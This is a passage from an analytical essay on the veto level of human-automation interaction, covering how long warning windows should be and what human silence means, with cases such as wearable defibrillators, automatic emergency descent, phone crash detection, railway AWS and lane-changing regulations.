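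Automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning does because it removes a step that can fail. This does not show that braking is better overall. In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, a false warning and a false braking are equally likely, but they point out that a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. They do not quantify the harm from either error, so their formulas alone are not enough to work out how many false brakings would outweigh the accidents prevented.

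The computer's error rate alone also does not determine p, the chance in the veto model that a braking is wrong. Suppose that one check in 1,000 is made in real danger, and that the computer detects 95 per cent of dangers and mistakes one safe check in 1,000 for a dangerous one. If the driver is not braking in any of these cases, about half of the computer's interventions will be wrong, because safe checks are so much more common than dangerous ones. A veto could prevent many wrong interventions in such a system, but the car would have to delay braking while the driver decided. Inagaki and Sheridan describe a similar conflict for warnings. A computer that waits to collect more information will raise fewer false alarms, but leaves the driver less time to react.

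Their second case is closer to a veto. A driver begins to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming from behind. The computer can warn the driver, block the steering, or make the wheel stiffer so that the driver can still turn it by pushing harder. Blocking prevents the most accidents. The stiffer wheel lets the driver overrule the computer, whether or not the computer is right. In the veto model's terms, a designer who chooses the stiffer wheel accepts some wrongful vetoes in exchange for some effective ones. This design has no veto window, since the driver resists the intervention while it is happening.

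In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan report, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept having their steering blocked. The computer never misjudged the traffic or the driver in these experiments, so mistakes cannot explain the drivers' reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but resist it when it prevents what they want to do. They suggest letting the human take back control, which the stiffer wheel allows.

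The best arrangement may also change within seconds. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) analysed an engine failure during takeoff. The pilot should abandon the takeoff if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and continue if it is above. Near that speed, the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide, and begin stopping the aircraft. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

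Inagaki compared expected losses and proved within the model that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has failed. In between, the choice depends on the circumstances. In the veto model, t falls as the aircraft accelerates, so a veto worth offering early in the takeoff may be worthless a few seconds later. A designer who uses one level of automation for the whole takeoff cannot allow for this.

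A clearer display could raise j and t without taking authority from the pilot. Inagaki suggested replacing the message "Engine failure" with "Go" or "Abort", because pilots sometimes misinterpret the original message, which means they should stop before V1 but continue after it. In later experiments, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer.

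Inagaki also reports a computer simulation in which he and two colleagues compared the veto level with the levels on either side of it, approval and inform-after. They simulated part of the emergency procedure for a burst steam generator tube in a nuclear power plant, which includes closing a valve to shut off the flow of coolant in a pipe, and varied the reliability of the operators and the automation. The veto level gave the shortest expected time to complete the tasks, and the inform-after level gave the lowest mental workload. In the model, W always slows the work down, but this result suggests that a veto may not always do so in practice. However, a fast procedure can still end with the wrong valve closed, and neither completion time nor workload measures the harm from that.

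### Where the calculation can mislead

The formula for q is correct only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps and on the action being wrong. A designer may instead measure the steps separately and multiply the averages, which gives the wrong q if the cause of the computer's error also affects the human. Suppose half of all wrong actions come from faulty sensor data that also feed the operator's display, so the operator never recognises those errors. If the operator recognises 60 per cent of the other errors, j is 0.3 instead of 0.6. In the longer-window example, q falls to about 0.21 and the loss rises to 1.99, so the veto has almost no advantage left.

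Overload can have a similar effect. Suppose an operator notices every warning and always responds in time during quiet hours, but in busy hours notices only 80 per cent of warnings and responds in time to 60 per cent of those. If quiet and busy hours are equally common, simple averages give the n of 0.9 and t of 0.8 used above. But if the computer makes all its mistakes in busy hours, q is 0.27 rather than 0.41.

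The published analyses make similar assumptions of independence. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the computer's monitoring of the traffic and its monitoring of the driver fail independently. Douer and Meyer assume that the human and the automation observe uncorrelated properties of a target, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signature. Independence is a sensible design aim, because an operator with a separate source of information can catch errors that are not apparent from the computer's own data. It is less safe to assume independence when the operator sees only what the computer displays.

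The probabilities also affect one another over time. In the example, 98 of every 100 warnings need no response. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes a cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms lead people to ignore automated advice. Warnings that never require a veto may well have the same effect. Suppose an improved computer is wrong only 1 per cent of the time. If the operator stays as alert as before, the loss at the veto level is 0.99, against 1.00 for acting at once. If the operator comes to notice only half of the warnings, the loss at the veto level rises to 1.17.

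An effective veto also rarely avoids the whole loss. The controller who forbids the climb still has to separate the two aircraft, and if that involves a loss of 30 units, each effective veto prevents a net loss of 70 units instead of 100. Using a single average loss also hides differences between errors. A supervisor who stops many small errors but misses the rare catastrophic one may have a fairly high q and prevent very little harm.

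Minimising the average loss may be the wrong goal, and Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. A designer who cared only about the worst possible outcome would gain nothing from the veto in the example, because a wrong action could still get through and cause the full loss of 100, plus the loss from waiting.

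## The warning, and what the human's silence means

A supervisor at the veto level does nothing most of the time, and the computer treats that as permission. Suppose an air traffic controller says nothing in the thirty seconds before the 2,000-foot climb. The controller may agree with the climb, but may also have missed the warning, still be deciding whether the climb is safe, or be unable to respond, perhaps because of a medical emergency or a frozen console. The computer receives the same input in all four cases, even though the controller has checked the climb only in the first.

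Silence can be weak evidence that an action is right. In the previous section's longer-window example, it lowers the chance that the action is wrong only from 2 per cent to about 1.2 per cent, because the human vetoes fewer than half of the wrong actions in time.

Silence can be much stronger evidence when the emergency prevents people from responding. A person whose heart has stopped cannot press a button, so an unpressed button suggests that the person needs help. The strength of this evidence depends on how often people are silent in real emergencies compared with false alarms. The veto level fits best where silence is much more common in real emergencies.

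### Wearable defibrillators

A wearable defibrillator is a vest for people temporarily at high risk of sudden cardiac death. Its electrodes monitor the heart continuously and can deliver an electric shock. *Sudden cardiac death while waiting* describes the LifeVest, a model available since 2001. When the vest detects a dangerous heart rhythm, it warns the wearer with a vibration or other tactile signal, a visual alarm and a sound. A conscious wearer can hold off the shock by pressing a response button. If the wearer has passed out and does not press it, the vest delivers a shock, and can give up to five in one episode. *No beneficial use of the wearable cardioverter defibrillator*, which covers patients from nine hospitals, gives a response time of 25 seconds for the fastest rhythms, above 200 to 220 beats per minute.

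The wearer can use this veto without knowing anything about heart rhythms. Ventricular fibrillation, the most dangerous rhythm, stops the heart from pumping and makes a person lose consciousness within seconds. Pressing the button therefore shows that the wearer is conscious, which is useful information the electrodes cannot supply.

*Therapy duration and improvement of ventricular function in de novo heart failure* shows how much that information can matter. Of 1,300 patients with newly diagnosed heart failure, 24 had a sustained dangerous rhythm in their first 90 days with the vest. The vest shocked seven of them. The other 17 used the buttons to prevent a shock. A device that relied on heart rhythm alone might have shocked them too, even though they were awake. They still had a serious heart problem, but they did not need a painful shock at that moment.

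The vest also shocks some people by mistake. In VEST, a randomised trial in patients who had recently had a heart attack, *Smart Wearables for Cardiac Monitoring* reports 20 appropriate shocks and nine inappropriate ones. The trial assigned 1,524 patients to the vest, according to *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, so each patient's chance of an inappropriate shock was well under 1 per cent over about three months, but nearly a third of the shocks were inappropriate. In the heart failure study, the vest shocked nine patients inappropriately, more than the seven it shocked appropriately in the first 90 days. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that does not call for this treatment, set off five of the nine inappropriate shocks, and the vest's misreading of electrical signals set off the other four.

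Silence could still be good evidence of a real emergency despite these results. Emergencies are so rare among wearers that even a few unanswered false alarms can cause a large share of the shocks.

False alarms are much more common than false shocks. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* found 3,019 of them among 134 patients at one hospital. All came from 78 of the patients, who had an average of about 39 each. *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* (Kovacs, Burri and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem from a Swiss registry. Wearers probably cancel many of these alarms, and others may stop by themselves before the response time runs out. But false alarms cause harm that a count of shocks doesn't measure. They can disturb sleep and cause anxiety, which is one reason people stop wearing the vest. In VEST, the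 group assigned to the vest did not have significantly fewer deaths from dangerous heart rhythms, and the investigators suggested that patients had not worn it enough.

### Automatic emergency descent

Airliners normally keep the cabin at the air pressure found at 6,000 to 8,000 feet. If the cabin loses pressure at cruising altitude, the pilots may have 15 seconds or less to act usefully, according to Airbus' *Safety Innovation #9* (2023). They have to put on oxygen masks at once and then descend to where people can breathe without them.

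In 2005, the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 did not realise that their cabin had failed to pressurise, and they lost consciousness. The aircraft flew on at cruising altitude until it ran out of fuel and crashed. In 2009, FlightGlobal mentioned the accident when it reported that Airbus was considering an automatic descent for the A350 that would begin only if the pilots failed to respond to an alert.

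Airbus built an automatic emergency descent system into the A350-1000. The system alerts the crew when cabin pressure falls below a set limit. If the crew does not react within 15 seconds, it engages the autopilot and takes the aircraft down quickly to a safer altitude. Pilots can also use it to start the descent themselves. Airbus (2018) described it as the first system of its kind on a large commercial aircraft.

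The window is about as long as a pilot without oxygen can still respond, so silence at the end of it is a reasonable sign that the crew is incapacitated. Misreading the silence would do little harm, because descending is also right in nearly every other case. Pilots who missed the alert need the descent as much as unconscious ones do, and pilots who are busy with their masks were going to descend anyway.

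Silence can also mean that the crew is still deciding what to do. In February 2021, the crew of a Qantas A330 flying from Sydney to Perth received a red warning that the cabin altitude was too high. The procedure was to put on masks and begin an emergency descent. Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, reports that the pilots doubted the warning because the aircraft's pressurisation data looked normal, so they consulted a manual. A computer with a 15-second limit could have wrongly treated their hesitation as incapacity.

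Even then, the procedure would have required the descent. An unnecessary emergency descent uses fuel and may take the aircraft through other traffic, but staying at altitude with an unconscious crew can kill everyone on board. An early version of the Airbus design would have reduced the traffic risk by first moving the aircraft to the right of its airway.

### Phones that call for help

Crash detection on phones and watches relies on the same reasoning, but its users are in far more varied situations. Apple introduced it in 2022 on the iPhone 14 and that year's watches. The device uses motion and other sensors to look for signs of a severe car crash, then sounds an alarm and shows an alert. Originally, the user had ten seconds to cancel or make the call, and then a second ten-second countdown began, with loud whoops and strong vibration. If the user still did not respond, the device called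 the emergency services and played a recorded message with its location.

In the winter of 2022–23, skiers' falls set off automated crash calls. The Colorado Sun reported in December 2022 that dispatchers in Summit County, which has four ski areas, had received 71 of these calls in one weekend, none of them for an emergency. Nearby counties were getting 15 to 30 a day. In Japan, fire and rescue departments in Nagano Prefecture counted 276 false calls from ski resorts between September and the middle of the winter, according to Semafor.

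Eastman, in *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*, reports that automatic notifications in Summit County rose from 111 in November to 338 in December and 524 in January 2023. MacRumors (2023) reported that Apple had already released updates in late 2022 to reduce false calls. The increase shows that the updates had not solved the problem, but it does not prove that they failed, because more people were skiing by January and more of them probably owned the new devices.

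Many skiers did not notice the countdown because their phones were deep in their pockets, under thick clothing. An unhurt driver who has braked hard will usually hear a phone in the car and cancel the call, but an unhurt skier may keep skiing without knowing that the phone has detected anything.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the value of silence as evidence. Suppose that 10 per cent of alerts in each place come from real emergencies, and that 80 per cent of people in a real emergency do not respond.

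| | In a car | On a ski slope |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that are real emergencies | 10% | 10% |
| People who are silent in a real emergency | 80% | 80% |
| People who are silent in a false alarm | 5% | 70% |
| **Chance that a silent person needs help** | **64%** | **11%** |

Silence raises the chance of a real emergency from 10 to 64 per cent in the car, but only to 11 per cent on the slope, where the countdown delays the call and adds almost no information. The real figures for skiers were probably worse, since the dispatchers found hardly any emergencies among the calls. The same technology worked as intended near Vail that December, when two iPhones called the dispatch centre at the same moment and both owners had been in a car crash.

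The dispatcher then has to work out what the silence means, so a default that is no trouble to the phone's owner can burden others. Richtel, who reported on the Summit County centre for the *New York Times*, describes operators who answered calls and heard nothing, which might have meant that the caller was too badly hurt to speak. One dispatcher called back and reached a man who was skiing. When nobody answered, the centre sent ski patrollers to the location. Trina Dummer, who ran the centre, worried that so many false calls would desensitise the dispatchers.

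Apple changed both the detection and the countdown. iMore reported further adjustments in iOS 16.3.1, in early 2023. *Apple Directs Users Not to Hang Up on Operators* (MacRumors, 2023) reported that Apple had also begun asking people who called by accident to stay on the line and explain, because dispatchers have to investigate a call that ends in silence. Apple later lengthened the second countdown from 10 to 30 seconds, which gives the user 40 seconds in all. The longer countdown was in place by watchOS 11, released in 2024, and remains in Apple's current instructions. The extra time helps someone who is looking for the phone, but it doesn't help a skier who never hears the alert.

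More recent figures come mostly from cars. Since 2018, new car models in the European Union have had to include eCall, a built-in system that calls the emergency services after a serious crash. In Britain, about a third of eCall's automatic calls in 2024 were false alarms, compared with about three quarters of the calls people made with the button, according to the RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025). The automatic calls often follow the release of an airbag, which is much better evidence of a crash than a jolt to a phone.

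Euro Security's *Automatic emergency calls keep control centres on their toes* (2025) gives a worse figure for Bavaria, repeating a news agency's report that more than 90 per cent of automatic alarms to control centres there were false. It attributes much of this to phones and watches. The British and Bavarian figures cover different mixtures of devices, so comparing them cannot show whether phones have improved since 2023.

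### When the driver cancels by reflex

Defibrillators and crash alerts go wrong when someone who could respond does not. British railways have long had the opposite problem of drivers responding without thinking.

The Automatic Warning System (AWS) uses magnets on the track, usually about 180 metres before a signal. If the signal is green, a bell sounds in the driver's cab. If the signal shows caution or danger, a horn sounds, and the driver has two to three seconds, depending on the type of train, to press a button. If the driver does not press it, the emergency brakes come on. Pressing the button stops the horn and displays a yellow and black disc, which drivers call the sunflower, as a reminder. The driver is then responsible for slowing the train.

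AWS handles silence well. A driver who has collapsed, fallen asleep or missed the horn cannot safely carry on, and braking is right in each case. Its weakness is the button, which vetoes the automatic braking. Pressing it is supposed to mean "I have seen the signal and will brake myself", but the equipment detects only the press.

On a busy line, a driver may pass many caution signals in a row and press a button to cancel the warning at each. Nearly all of those cancellations are correct, because the driver then slows down. But the same horn sounds for yellow and red signals, and pressing the button becomes a habit, so a driver can eventually do it without taking in what the signal shows. In the veto model, that driver resembles a supervisor who vetoes everything, because the automatic brakes never come on, even when the train needs them.

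In October 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and ran into an express, killing 31 people. The driver had cancelled the Automatic Warning System (AWS) warning for that signal and continued. The driver died in the crash, so nobody could ask whether the press was a reflex. It would be wrong to blame reflex alone, because the signal was hard to see and the driver had little experience. But AWS had no way to distinguish a considered press from an automatic one. Where fitted, the newer Train Protection and Warning System brakes a train that passes a red signal whether or not the driver has pressed anything.

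An earlier accident a few kilometres away suggests that AWS was still useful. At Southall in September 1997, a high-speed train running with its AWS switched off passed warning signals and hit a freight train, killing seven people and injuring 139. The AWS horn might have drawn the driver's attention to the signals in time. A warning can prevent accidents by alerting people, even if the automatic action it announces rarely happens.

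People can also disable the automation altogether. In March 2015, the driver of a steam-hauled charter train near Wootton Bassett in Wiltshire did not acknowledge an AWS warning for a speed restriction in time, and the brakes came on. The crew released them by isolating the AWS equipment, which also disabled the protection for the signals ahead. The train then passed a red signal and stopped across a main line, which another train had passed through 44 seconds earlier. Nobody was hurt. The crew had treated the braking as a nuisance, as people tend to do with warnings that seldom matter to them.

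### What makes people notice a warning

A warning has to reach the person through a sense that is free at the time. The defibrillator's tactile alarm works under clothing because the vest is against the body. A watch touches the body too, but Clarke, in *An alarming number of 911 calls*, reports that a sheriff's office in Idaho blamed winter clothing for skiers' failure to notice or cancel their watches' alarms. With a jacket over the wrist and a helmet over the ears, a skier may neither feel nor hear the alarm. Apple's phones now add flashing lights and read the alert aloud, which helps someone who cannot see the screen but does little when the phone is in an inside pocket.

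Making warnings rare limits the cry-wolf effect and cancelling by habit, but a person who almost never hears a warning may not know what to make of it. The Qantas pilots noticed their warning but did not believe it. They needed a quick way to tell whether the sensor or the cabin was at fault, rather than a louder alarm.

The number of systems one person watches also matters, because their warnings can overlap. Suppose each system gives six warnings an hour at random times, each with a thirty-second window. If an operator supervises four systems, a new warning has a 14 per cent chance of starting while another is still running. With twenty systems, the chance is 61 per cent. Real warnings are likely to overlap more than this, because a single storm or network fault can set off many at once. An operator who handles each warning well in a test with one system may therefore miss many at work,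 and the computer will act each time as if the operator had consented.

A system can reduce the ambiguity by checking whether anyone is there. According to heise online's *eCall system*, a phone that probably hit the ground and broke set off a large rescue operation near Olsberg, Germany, in August 2025 or earlier. Rescuers could not reach anyone on the phone because its owner had lost it, so even a longer countdown could not have produced a response.

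Apple's watches make a better check after a hard fall. According to Apple's *Safety Features & Privacy*, a watch that detects movement waits for the wearer to respond and does not call on its own. If the wearer has been immobile for about a minute, the watch starts a 30-second countdown and then calls. On Sheridan's scale, it stays at the approval level while the wearer is moving and switches to the veto level when the wearer is still. Its response to silence therefore depends on evidence about what the silence means. That evidence is imperfect, since an injured person may crawl and an unhurt one may lie still, and the Idaho sheriff's complaint was about fall detection on watches.

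An air traffic control system could also separate the possibilities by having one button for "I have seen this" and another for "stop". If the controller pressed neither, the computer could sound a stronger alarm or pass the warning to a colleague before it sent the instruction to climb. Pressing only the first would at least confirm that someone had received the warning. This could fail because, as the history of AWS suggests, controllers who had to acknowledge hundreds of warnings might soon do it by habit. Requiring them to give a detail specific to the case, such as the aircraft's call sign, would make that less likely but leave less time to judge the climb.

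## The length of the veto window

A controller can veto the climb only if the time needed fits within the time available. The time needed runs from the warning until the controller has noticed it, judged the climb and pressed the button. It includes the time spent reading out a call sign to show that someone is paying attention. The time available runs from the warning until the last moment the computer can start the climb without the delay causing harm.

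The veto window must be long enough for the human to decide but short enough for the automation to act in time. Suppose that a controller needs 12 seconds to decide and the aircraft must start to separate within 40. Any window from 12 to 40 seconds will work. If the aircraft must start to separate within 8 seconds, no window will work, because the controller needs longer than that to decide. A radar that detects conflicts earlier would help, and a clearer display might too.

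Delay often does a little harm before it does a lot, for instance by forcing an aircraft to climb more steeply, so there is no single moment by which the automation must act. The time a person needs to decide on a veto also varies from person to person and from hour to hour, so a designer can only estimate how often a window of a given length will be long enough.

### What each extra second buys

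Suppose that tests show controllers' response times to be lognormal, which means that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Most responses then come fairly quickly, but a long tail comes much later. Let the median be 8 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm 0.5. The chance that a controller responds within w seconds is

t = Φ(ln(w ÷ 8) ÷ 0.5)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a 10-second window, ln(10 ÷ 8) is 0.22, dividing by 0.5 gives 0.45, and Φ(0.45) is about 0.67.

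This t is one of the four probabilities in the earlier formula for an effective veto. To see the value of a longer window, suppose that vetoes that always came in time would prevent an average loss of 1 unit per action, and that each second of waiting adds a loss of 0.02 units. The example ignores wrongful vetoes.

| Veto window | Chance of responding in time | Loss prevented | Loss from waiting | Net gain |
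|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 17% | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 10 seconds | 67% | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 15 seconds | 90% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 20 seconds | 97% | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 30 seconds | 99.6% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Each second of waiting adds the same loss, but some seconds catch many more responses than others. Only about 2.5 per cent of responses arrive in the first three seconds. Lengthening the window from 5 seconds to 6 catches another 11 per cent, while lengthening it from 15 to 16 catches only another 2 per cent. That last gain roughly equals the loss from waiting the extra second, so the best window here is about 16 seconds.

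The best window gets shorter as waiting becomes more harmful. When waiting does 0.06 units of harm a second, the best window is about 11 seconds, and the benefit of the veto barely exceeds the harm of waiting. Above about 0.07 units a second, no window is worth having.

Averages are a poor guide to the right length. The mean response time in this example is about 9 seconds, and a window that short would cut off 40 per cent of responses. A wider spread also calls for a longer window. If the median stayed at 8 seconds but the standard deviation of the logarithm rose to 0.8, perhaps because some controllers were tired or busy, catching 90 per cent of responses would take about 22 seconds instead of 15. A test on rested volunteers who know that a warning is coming will probably understate both the median and the spread.

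### Fixed windows and windows that depend on context

A veto window of fixed length suits every decision only if the time available is always about the same, and on a spacecraft that time varies enormously. In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, Proud, Hart and Mrozinski describe a scale they developed at NASA in 2003 for the flight-management software of the Orbital Space Plane, a planned crew vehicle. They divided the software's functions into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a scheme from the military theorist John Boyd, and gave each kind of function its own set of eight levels.

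NASA's scale for acting has two veto levels where Sheridan's has one. They fall between level 3, where the computer needs human approval, and level 6, where it reports its action afterwards. At level 4, the designers program the human's time limit for a veto in advance, while at level 5 the limit depends on the context.

Suppose half of a spacecraft's decisions can wait 6 seconds and the other half can wait 20. A pre-programmed window can then last at most 6 seconds without ever causing harmful delay, and a person with the response times above would answer in time in 28 per cent of cases. If the computer instead allows the full time available in each case, the person would answer in time in 28 per cent of the urgent cases and 97 per cent of the others, or 62 per cent overall.

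Proud and colleagues count the context-dependent window as more autonomous, presumably because the computer also decides how long the human gets. In the example, though, the human has more influence at the higher level. A varying window also requires the person to look at a clock, whereas someone who always has 15 seconds learns how long that is. The same error may also cause the computer to misjudge both the action and the time available. If it has measured an approaching aircraft's speed wrongly, for example, both the climb and the countdown may be wrong.

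Waiting can also give the software time to reach a better choice, as in an example from NASA's questionnaire for designers. During a launch, sensor trends show that an engine will shut down in 20 seconds. The software chooses Morón, in Spain, as the best emergency landing site. A human knows that the engine will keep running for those 20 seconds and that secondary engines will then ignite, which makes Zaragoza the better choice. The software switches to Zaragoza only after the shutdown.

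If the software could commit the craft to Morón after a 5-second window, somebody would have to work this out and object within 5 seconds. If the window lasted until the shutdown, the software would correct itself even if nobody objected. Delay can therefore prevent errors without a veto, as long as better information is coming and the decision can wait for it.

The questionnaire asks designers how much time each function allows. According to it, decisions during ascent and re-entry may be needed within milliseconds, faster than any person could answer. Functions used during ascent therefore tended to be rated as more autonomous than those used in orbit. Proud and colleagues had not yet calibrated the scores against the scale, so a score of 5 did not reliably correspond to level 5. Designers could use the questionnaire to rank functions against one another, but not to choose between the two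 veto levels.

### Decisions that leave no time for a veto

If an engine fails just below V1, the speed beyond which the aircraft should continue its takeoff, the pilot has only one or two seconds to begin stopping. In the lognormal example, the chance of responding within 2 seconds is about 0.3 per cent. Trained pilots watching for a failure are much quicker, but even if their median response time were 2 seconds, with the same spread, half of their vetoes would miss a 2-second window and 92 per cent would miss a 1-second window.

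During takeoff, the proposed action can also become wrong while the computer waits for a veto. At 150 knots an aircraft covers about 77 metres of runway a second, and it is still accelerating. If the computer proposes to abandon the takeoff just below V1 and then waits two seconds for a veto, the aircraft may pass V1 in the meantime, after which it should no longer abandon the takeoff.

Emergency braking is simpler, because delay makes the same action less effective. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour that can slow by 8 metres per second every second needs about 48 metres to stop. If it starts braking at that distance from a stationary lorry, it stops just in time. If it first waits one second for the driver to object, it covers 28 metres before braking and hits the lorry at about 76 kilometres an hour.

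The car could warn the driver earlier, when the lorry was 150 metres away, and leave more than three seconds for a veto. But at that distance many drivers would still brake or steer by themselves, and the computer would interrupt them far more often.

The automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor presents a similar choice. Stopping the reactor unnecessarily loses electricity, while stopping it late can damage the core, so operators lose little by reviewing the decision only afterwards. The takeoff is a harder case because both mistakes are dangerous. An aircraft that stops needlessly from high speed may run off the end of the runway. When there is no time for a veto, whether the computer should act depends on how reliable it is and which mistake is worse.

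Sometimes a person's own actions make the veto unnecessary. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, heard a ground-collision warning telling them to pull up. They pulled back on the controls and demanded full thrust, but forgot to retract the speed brakes, the wing panels they had raised for the descent. Inagaki (2004), in *Function Allocation between Humans and Machines*, cites the view that the aircraft would have escaped if a computer had retracted them automatically. Waiting for the pilots to object would have wasted seconds, because it was already clear from their demand for full thrust that they no longer wanted the speed brakes raised.

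### Level 6.5

Toshiyuki Inagaki, Makoto Itoh and Neville Moray added level 6.5 to Sheridan's scale for cases like these. At this level, the computer executes the action automatically "after telling the human what it is going to do". In *Human-Machine Collaborations for Sensible Automated Driving*, Inagaki (2016) credits this wording to a 1998 paper by the three. The human gets a warning but no veto window. At the inform-after level, the human gets no warning either.

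Inagaki's paper of 2004 compares four ways in which a car could respond when the vehicle ahead slows sharply on a motorway.

| What the car does | Level |
|---|---|
| Tells the driver to brake | 4 |
| Tells the driver to brake, then brakes if the driver does not react quickly | 6 |
| Announces that it is braking as it begins to brake | 6.5 |
| Brakes, then reports that it has done so | 7 |

The designs at levels 4 and 6 assume that there is some time to spare, and the other two assume that there is none. The veto in the level 6 design is odd because the driver prevents the automatic braking mainly by braking first. A driver who thinks the car should not brake at all, perhaps because a lorry is close behind, would need another way to refuse.

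The announcement at level 6.5 cannot change the action, but Inagaki argues that it should reduce automation surprise, the confusion of a person who cannot tell what a machine is doing or why. A driver who feels the car brake hard without explanation may suspect a fault and press the accelerator. Hearing "braking" at the same moment gives the driver a reason not to interfere, and may also prompt them to look for the danger that the car has detected. But speaking takes time, and a car that finished a sentence before it braked would lose some of the time that level 6.5 is meant to save.

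The evidence for level 6.5 comes from the same research programme as Inagaki's takeoff model, including experiments on managing faults under time pressure. Like that model, it supports letting a computer act without permission when time is short. It is weaker support for the announcement, because level 7 also lets the computer act without permission, and in the 2004 paper reduced surprise is a design aim, not a measured result.

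Inagaki also uses level 6.5 to argue against the principle, common in aviation, that the human must always have the final decision. He writes that anyone who held to it strictly could go no higher than the approval level, and would have to reject automatic braking even when the driver had no time to respond. He doubts that many readers would accept this. The argument is persuasive for braking, since the driver usually wants to brake too, but it is less persuasive when a person might have good reasons to refuse, and losing the veto matters most in those cases.

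A veto window sometimes does harm even when there is time for one. In another of Inagaki's examples, a lane-keeping system detects that the driver has almost stopped steering and announces that it will switch itself off in 10 seconds unless the driver becomes more active. This is automation at the veto level. A driver who misses the message loses the assistance without knowing it, and may be startled when the car goes straight on at the next bend.

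The system gives this warning only to drivers who appear inattentive, and ten seconds might be enough only for an alert one. Drivers who don't respond are more likely to be unfit to steer, yet the system then makes them steer. A longer window would not solve this problem. For more highly automated cars, Inagaki (2016) proposes that when the system can no longer drive normally, it should announce that it is entering an emergency mode and immediately bring the car to a safe condition. The outcome of this design, which he places at level 6.5, does not depend on whether the driver is listening.

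### Five seconds to answer a collision advisory

Airline pilots have more time to respond to a warning than drivers do. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) detects another aircraft on a dangerous path and tells the pilots to climb or descend. According to Inagaki, it does this 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and the pilots can avoid a collision if they begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds. Ground proximity warnings come 20 to 30 seconds before impact. A driver who receives a collision warning has only a few seconds to begin avoiding the obstacle, and usually has much less training than a pilot.

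TCAS is at level 4 because it recommends a manoeuvre but cannot carry it out. Inagaki's reason for this limit is that an instruction to descend may be dangerous if the aircraft is already low. But ignoring the advice is dangerous too. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their advice, instructing one crew to climb and the other to descend. Inagaki mentions a disaster that followed when one crew did the opposite of what it was instructed to do. He suggests that designers consider a version that carries out the advice by default but lets the pilot veto it when it is clearly wrong.

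A version that acted unless pilots vetoed it would have to give them more than the present 5 seconds to object. Pilots now have 5 seconds to begin a practised manoeuvre in response to a familiar alarm. If their median response time is 2.5 seconds, with the same spread as before, about 92 per cent would begin in time. Deciding that the advice is wrong takes longer, because the pilot has to compare it with the aircraft's height, the terrain and whatever is visible outside. If that raised the median to 8 seconds, only 17 per cent would object within 5 seconds.

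The designer could not lengthen the window without giving the advice earlier, because the aircraft has to begin its manoeuvre by the end of the 5 seconds. Earlier advice would depend on a longer forecast of both flight paths and would probably be wrong more often. A veto might still be useful for errors that a pilot can recognise at once, such as an order to descend when the aircraft is just above the ground, but the window would be too short for subtler errors.

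### Manoeuvres that a car starts by itself

International rules now allow some cars to change lane without asking the driver. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that steer and control a car's speed while the driver remains responsible for the car. Carmakers call these systems "Level 2", on a scale for road vehicles that is unrelated to Sheridan's. The European Union, Britain and Japan are among those that apply UNECE's vehicle standards.

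Under the regulation, if the car proposes a manoeuvre for the driver to confirm and the driver does not respond, the car must not go ahead. This corresponds to the approval level. A manoeuvre that the system initiates needs no confirmation, but the driver must have had "sufficient notice to react", and the car must not begin while it detects that the driver is disengaged. This is close to the veto level, because the car goes ahead unless the driver stops it.

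The 2024 text requires the car to inform the driver at least three seconds before a manoeuvre that it starts itself, but only "where possible". The requirement for sufficient notice has no such exception. Like Sheridan and Verplank's original wording, this requirement makes the designer responsible for the timing. Manufacturers must explain to the approval authority when the driver receives the information and how this timing ensures an appropriate response.

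Drivers can cancel the manoeuvre by steering, braking or switching the system off. Overriding it by steering must not take more than 50 newtons of force, roughly what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram weight. The same controls work after the manoeuvre has begun, so a driver who misses the notice may still be able to correct the car.

Whether three seconds is long enough depends on what the driver was doing when the window opened. An attentive driver with a median response time of 1.5 seconds, and the same spread as before, would respond in time in about 92 per cent of cases. If the driver needed a median of 8 seconds to look round, find the approaching motorcycle and realise that the lane change was wrong, the figure would be 2.5 per cent. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels 108 metres in three seconds.

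The rules on attention also leave a gap. A driver who has looked away counts as visually engaged again after looking back for at least 200 milliseconds, though the manufacturer may need to require longer, depending on the situation. At the minimum, a driver could miss almost all of the notice, look up a fifth of a second before the lane change, and still meet the attention requirement.

The 2024 regulation left its detailed requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres blank, to be filled in later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a supplement removed the references to these manoeuvres from the original version so that nobody would think they were already approved. The detailed requirements came in a revised version, the 01 series of amendments. This version has been binding on the countries that apply the regulation since 26 September 2025, according to a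 United Nations notice (2025).

The system was at first permitted to start a lane change only on a motorway and only while the driver's hands were on the wheel, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN working party cautious on driving features that blur the lines* (2025). The council campaigns for road safety and has opposed much of what was permitted later.

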